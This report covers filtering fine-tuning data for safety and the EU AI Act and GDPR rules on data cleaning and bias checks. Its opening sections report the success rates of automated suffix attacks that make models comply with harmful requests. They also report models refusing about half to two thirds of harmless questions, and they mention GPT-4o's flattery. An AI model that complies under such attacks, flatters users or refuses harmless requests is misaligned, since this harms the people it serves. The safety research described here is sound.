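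In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) screened Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 fine-tuning examples. They compared the direction in which each example pushes the model's weights with the directions for 43,469 unsafe answers, then removed the 20% of examples that matched most closely. To save time, they used only the last four layers of a very small model. The calculation took about an hour on eight H100s, which are expensive AI processors.

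They trained four models on the remaining data and then attacked them with software. The software searches for a string of characters that, when added to a harmful request, makes the model comply. The table shows how often these attacks succeeded, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | 20% removed by a judging model | 20% removed by *Follow the Gradient* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
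| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

The gain is clearest for the three small models. For the largest model, removing examples at random accounts for two of the 4.7 points. The filter had little effect on the models' ordinary skills or on how often they refused harmless questions. With or without it, they refused about half to two thirds of the harmless questions on that test.

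When Reddy and colleagues removed 40% of the examples instead of 20%, attacks on the small Llama model succeeded 39% of the time, slightly more than with no filtering. The larger cut had probably started to remove examples that support safety. Even the 20% filter discarded 39% of a subset meant to teach models to handle disguised harmful requests. It also removed English conversations more often than those in other languages, so a team that uses such a filter should compare retention rates by group.

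*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's internal activity instead. The method takes 100 harmful requests, each with one answer that complies and one that refuses, and calculates the average difference in activity between the two kinds of answer, called the "compliance direction". It then scores each training reply by how far it moves the activity in that direction and drops the highest-scoring replies.

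Removing the top-scoring 20% of 10,000 Alpaca examples reduced Llama 3.1's harmful answers on one test from 61.75% to 32.5%. The original model gave harmful answers only 11% of the time, so much of the damage remained. With Dolly data, the rate fell from 80.5% to 47%. Removing the same share of the Alpaca data with another scoring method lowered the rate only to 58.25%, which suggests that the improvement came from choosing the right examples. Scoring 10,000 examples took half an hour on one processor.

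The tools flag different kinds of examples as risky. The Dolly examples that *DataShield* scored as riskiest had longer answers and were often open-ended questions or requests for ideas. *Follow the Gradient* more often removed direct answers and simple programming tasks, and in about half of the main subsets the removed examples were clearly shorter than the rest. A company that removed all its open-ended advice for safety might also make its assistant worse at giving advice. How much of that loss to accept is a value choice that the safety score doesn't settle.

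### What a company can do without researchers

A support or HR team can run a before-and-after test with a spreadsheet. If it writes 50 questions and has both versions of the assistant answer each one five times, it has 500 answers to read. At half a minute each, that takes just over four hours. The answers should be shuffled first so that readers don't know which version produced them. Staff who deal with customers are well placed to write the questions, and people from the affected groups should check whether the wording is realistic.

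With so few questions, the team should investigate even a single serious failure, and ask several more versions of that question before drawing a conclusion. It can ignore small changes in the average.

Companies that fine-tune through a provider upload their examples and use the resulting model over the internet. They can't see its weights, but they can still test its behavior. Dubiński and colleagues found the hidden effects of their recipes in models they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. Companies can also run a with-and-without comparison, as long as the provider accepts another training job.

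According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organizations in May 2026, and active customers won't be able to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. A customer who finds a fault in February 2027 could therefore demonstrate it but couldn't train a corrected version at OpenAI. Customers should also keep their own copies of their questions and the original model's answers, because OpenAI plans to shut down its testing platform on November 30, 2026.

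Attribution and *DataShield* need access to a model's weights. A company could score its examples with a small open model and hope the scores apply to the provider's model. This approach has some support, since scores from one small Qwen model in *Follow the Gradient* also helped Llama and Olmo models. But in a separate test on insecure code, Reddy and colleagues used a Qwen model to score examples against harmful answers written by a Mistral model. The Qwen model ranked the insecure example above the secure one only 24.7% of the time, far worse than guessing. Scores from a stand-in model are more useful for choosing which records to read than for deciding what to delete.

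### Questions nobody asked

A list of test questions covers only the faults that someone thought of. OpenAI's required launch tests missed GPT-4o's flattery because none of them measured it. Attribution has the same limitation. If a company's assistant is condescending to older customers, someone has to notice and provide examples before attribution can be used to find the cause. Reddy and colleagues searched for examples that resemble unsafe answers in general and didn't test for specific faults such as sycophancy.

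People who try the assistant on their own problems, in their own words, can find faults that a prepared list would miss. The team can then add each confirmed fault to the list for the next version. Rare faults will still get through. If one conversation in 1,000 goes wrong, a trial of 300 conversations has only about a 26% chance of including one. A customer will probably be the first to see such a fault, and its cause will be much harder to find if nobody knows which records and settings produced the model.

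## What must be recorded, and who is legally responsible?

The person who knows why a filter has a certain threshold may have left the company by the time an assistant gives a bad answer. A written record of each cleaning decision preserves the reason. European Union law will require similar records for a limited class of AI systems, but not before December 2027.

### A record of one decision

A useful record contains the exact rule, the reason for it, the name or role of whoever approved it, a count of what it removed, and a date for reviewing it. The table shows an invented entry for an online appliance shop preparing tickets for fine-tuning.

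| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Drop any ticket in which the customer wrote fewer than eight words. Run this after removing spam and before deduplication. |
| Reason | Most of these messages are thanks or requests for an update. The shop accepts losing some short fault reports so that the assistant doesn't learn empty replies. |
| Approved by | Head of customer service, November 16, 2026, on a proposal from the data engineer |
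| What it removed | 1,320 of 12,000 tickets (11%): 760 of 4,000 from the app (19%) and 560 of 8,000 from email (7%) |
| What a reader found | Of 150 discarded tickets read from each channel, 12 from the app and 3 from email were useful. |
| Correction | Restore those 15, then search the other discards for "smoke", "hot" and "burning". |
| Review | May 2027, or before the assistant starts answering questions about faults |

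The sample suggests that the rule removed about 72 useful tickets, 8% of the 760 from the app and 2% of the 560 from email. The overall loss was 11%, but app users lost tickets at nearly three times the rate of email users.

The second sentence of the reason states the value choice. An employee who thinks fault reports matter more can object to it. That would be difficult if the entry gave only "noise removal" as the reason. The head of customer service approves the rule because the engineer has no special knowledge of whose problems the assistant should cover. Naming an approver also helps where, as Gopinath and colleagues found, no single role is responsible for the whole chain.

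Default settings need an entry too, even if the only reason for keeping them is that the vendor's values seemed acceptable. At AFIR, an entry for the maximum input length might have saved weeks of blaming the model.

### Datasheets

The best-known format for documenting data is the datasheet for datasets, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018. A datasheet answers standard questions about a whole dataset, such as why people created it, how they collected and cleaned it, and which uses are unsuitable. It mainly helps people who receive a dataset from someone else. A team writes a decision record for its own use, while it can still change the rule.

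A support team that never shares its archive would probably gain more from decision records than from a datasheet. Whoever inherits the archive would want a datasheet, but the team could assemble much of it from those records.

There seems to be little published evidence on how often companies complete either document, or whether anyone reads it afterward. Experience with other documentation isn't encouraging, since NVIDIA's notes on its filter thresholds and New York City's summary of its chatbot test both left out information that a later reader needed.

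### Article 10 of the AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act regulates data preparation for "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's credit. The amended wording, given in *Article 10* of the European Commission's online guide to the Act, requires developers to manage their training, validation and testing data in a way that suits the system's purpose. The requirement explicitly covers "annotation, labelling, cleaning, updating, enrichment and aggregation". Developers must also consider where the data came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected.

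The list also includes formulating assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". A developer covered by Article 10 would therefore have to address explicitly whether a closed ticket means a solved problem, or whether medical costs reflect medical need.

Developers must examine the data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps against any they find. The datasets must be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. They must also suit the setting in which the system will operate and the people it will be used on. A filter that removed most applications by second-language speakers could therefore break these rules even if every remaining application was accurate.

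Article 10 sets no minimum retention rate and doesn't specify which groups to compare. Words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently" leave many value choices to the developer, who must be able to defend them.

Its requirements for retrieval are much weaker. If developers build a high-risk system without training a model, these data requirements apply only to the testing data. A summary at the top of the European Commission page suggests they apply more broadly, but it isn't legally binding. If a public agency adds a search index of eligibility rules to a finished model, the indexed documents are, on a plain reading, neither training nor testing data, so Article 10 wouldn't cover them, although it would cover the agency's test questions. It is less clear whether a system counts as built without training when another company trained its model.

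An outdated eligibility rule in the index could still cause legal trouble, because the Act has separate requirements for how accurately high-risk systems perform.

### The dates in force

As of December 2026, nobody has to comply with Article 10 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 10, when it took effect on July 27, 2026.

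| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| December 2, 2027 | The rules start to apply to listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| August 2, 2028 | The rules start to apply to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices |
| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

A private company that starts using a recruitment system before December 2027 has to comply only if the system's design later changes significantly, so companies have some reason to launch early and avoid major changes. The amended provision doesn't specify whether retraining on newly cleaned data counts as a significant change.

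Lawmakers delayed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. A company that follows a "harmonised standard", one the EU has officially recognized, can presume it meets the matching legal requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had published one standard by then, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. A company preparing data now has little official detail on how to satisfy Article 10.

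### Which assistants are high-risk

Most assistants that answer customers or staff are probably not high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the Act has an exhaustive list of specific uses in eight areas, including employment and essential services. A system's intended purpose decides whether it falls under one of those uses. An assistant that drafts replies to support tickets about late parcels would normally fall outside the list, but a model trained on the same tickets to evaluate support staff could fall within it.

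Having a person review the output doesn't change the classification. A company can claim an exemption for a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless the system profiles people. A company can't avoid the rules by splitting the work between several models. If one model summarizes job applications and another ranks them using the summaries, the European Commission draft would treat the two as a single system.

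The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that these guidelines were open for comment until July 23, 2026, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The firm also reports that organizations regularly ask whether general tools such as Microsoft Copilot are automatically high-risk because people could use them for anything. The draft's emphasis on intended purpose suggests that a possible use isn't enough to make a tool high-risk, but a company that adapts such a tool for a listed use can become responsible for it.

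### When fine-tuning makes a company a provider

The Act places the heaviest duties on the "provider", broadly the company that develops a model or system and supplies it under its own name. An organization that only uses a system is a "deployer" and has lighter duties. A company can become the provider of a model by fine-tuning it, and the provider of a system by using the model to build a high-risk one.

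A company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model is very unlikely to become the legal provider of the modified model. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the EU AI Act itself doesn't settle who is responsible after fine-tuning. Under the European Commission's non-binding *General FAQ*, the company becomes the provider only if fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. Even then, it has to document only its changes and the new training data.

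Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. A company that trains a model with seven billion weights on 5,000 tickets of 500 tokens each, going through the tickets three times, therefore uses about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations. That is about 100,000 times below the threshold that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives, which is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3 × 10²².

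Computing power doesn't affect who counts as the provider of a high-risk system. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) gives the example of creating an agent to sift CVs. A company that fine-tuned a chat model on 500 old hiring decisions to rank applicants would therefore have a provider's duties, including those in Article 10, once the rules apply.

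It is harder to tell when a new round of fine-tuning substantially modifies an already high-risk system. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, noted in June that the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on this.

When responsibility passes to a new provider, the original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and give access for testing. It doesn't have to do so if it had clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. If someone in HR builds a CV ranker despite such a term, the company could take on all the new provider's duties without any right to that help.

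### Holding sensitive data to check for bias

To compare retention rates by ethnicity or disability, a company needs data that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits it from using unless an exception applies, as *EU digital laws mapping the interplays EU AI Act* explains. The protected categories include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. They don't include age, branch or preferred language, so a company can compare those groups under the ordinary privacy rules. Dialect is a difficult case because it can reveal someone's ethnic origin.

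The 2026 amendments widened an exception for finding and correcting bias, which previously covered only providers of high-risk systems. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, providers and deployers of other AI systems can use it too, including a company with an ordinary support assistant. Unlike Article 10, this exception is already in force. It permits checks for serious bias but "does not create any obligation" to carry them out.

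The use of sensitive data must be strictly necessary, and a company can't rely on the exception if synthetic or anonymized data would work. For example, invented names are enough to test redaction software, but measuring which customers' tickets a filter removed is harder without real information about those customers.

The company must also protect the data, restrict access and record why it needed them. It can't let other parties see them, which could make it hard to use an outside auditor. It must delete them once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if their retention period ends. In January 2026, two EU data-protection bodies recommended keeping the exception narrow and well safeguarded, according to National Law Review.

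If the shop changes its filter six months later, it may therefore no longer have the information to repeat the comparison. It can keep the totals for each group, but a total can identify someone if the group includes only one customer at a small branch.

### Deleting records without losing the explanation

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act generally leaves the GDPR in force. The GDPR limits how long companies may keep personal data and in many cases lets people demand that a company delete it. But a company needs the original tickets to read what a filter discarded or to retrain a model without one cleaning step.

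A team can reduce this conflict by reading its sample soon after cleaning. It can then delete the discards on a fixed date and keep the rule, the code and the counts. The appliance shop's entry contains no customer quotations, because a quotation could be personal data that someone later asks the shop to delete.

If the team also keeps a list of the ticket numbers used in each training run, it can find a customer's tickets and leave them out of the next run. The list may itself count as personal data, so it needs its own deletion date. Keeping the list doesn't remove the tickets' influence from a model already trained on them. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists planned joint guidelines on how the AI Act and data-protection law fit together.

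### What the law leaves to companies

Outside the high-risk uses, the AI Act doesn't require a support team to justify its length filter or compare retention rates. The amended Act requires companies that provide or deploy AI to support "AI literacy" among the staff who work with it, but a general training course could easily leave out data cleaning. California's law on race-blind charging regulates redaction directly, but only in prosecutors' case files.

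Companies can still be liable for the result, as Air Canada was for its chatbot's advice. A record could help a company show that it took reasonable care. The same record could also show that someone knew of a problem and approved the rule anyway, which may be one reason companies are reluctant to write such records.

More paperwork doesn't necessarily mean more scrutiny. A busy team can copy the last entry, give "better quality" as the reason and treat the signature as proof that someone checked. Paperwork is also a burden. Lawmakers acknowledged in an EU regulation that complying with the AI Act had become more burdensome than expected, and they are giving smaller companies a simplified documentation form.

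Entries are harder to fake if they contain something another person can check. Someone with access to the shop's tickets could recount the removals and reread the sample before the shop deletes the discards. A manager could choose two entries a year and have someone outside the team repeat the work.

It is still uncertain whether teams that keep such records make better decisions. The appliance shop's sample takes about five hours to read, while the entry takes perhaps fifteen minutes to write. A team short of time should shorten the entry before reading less of the sample.
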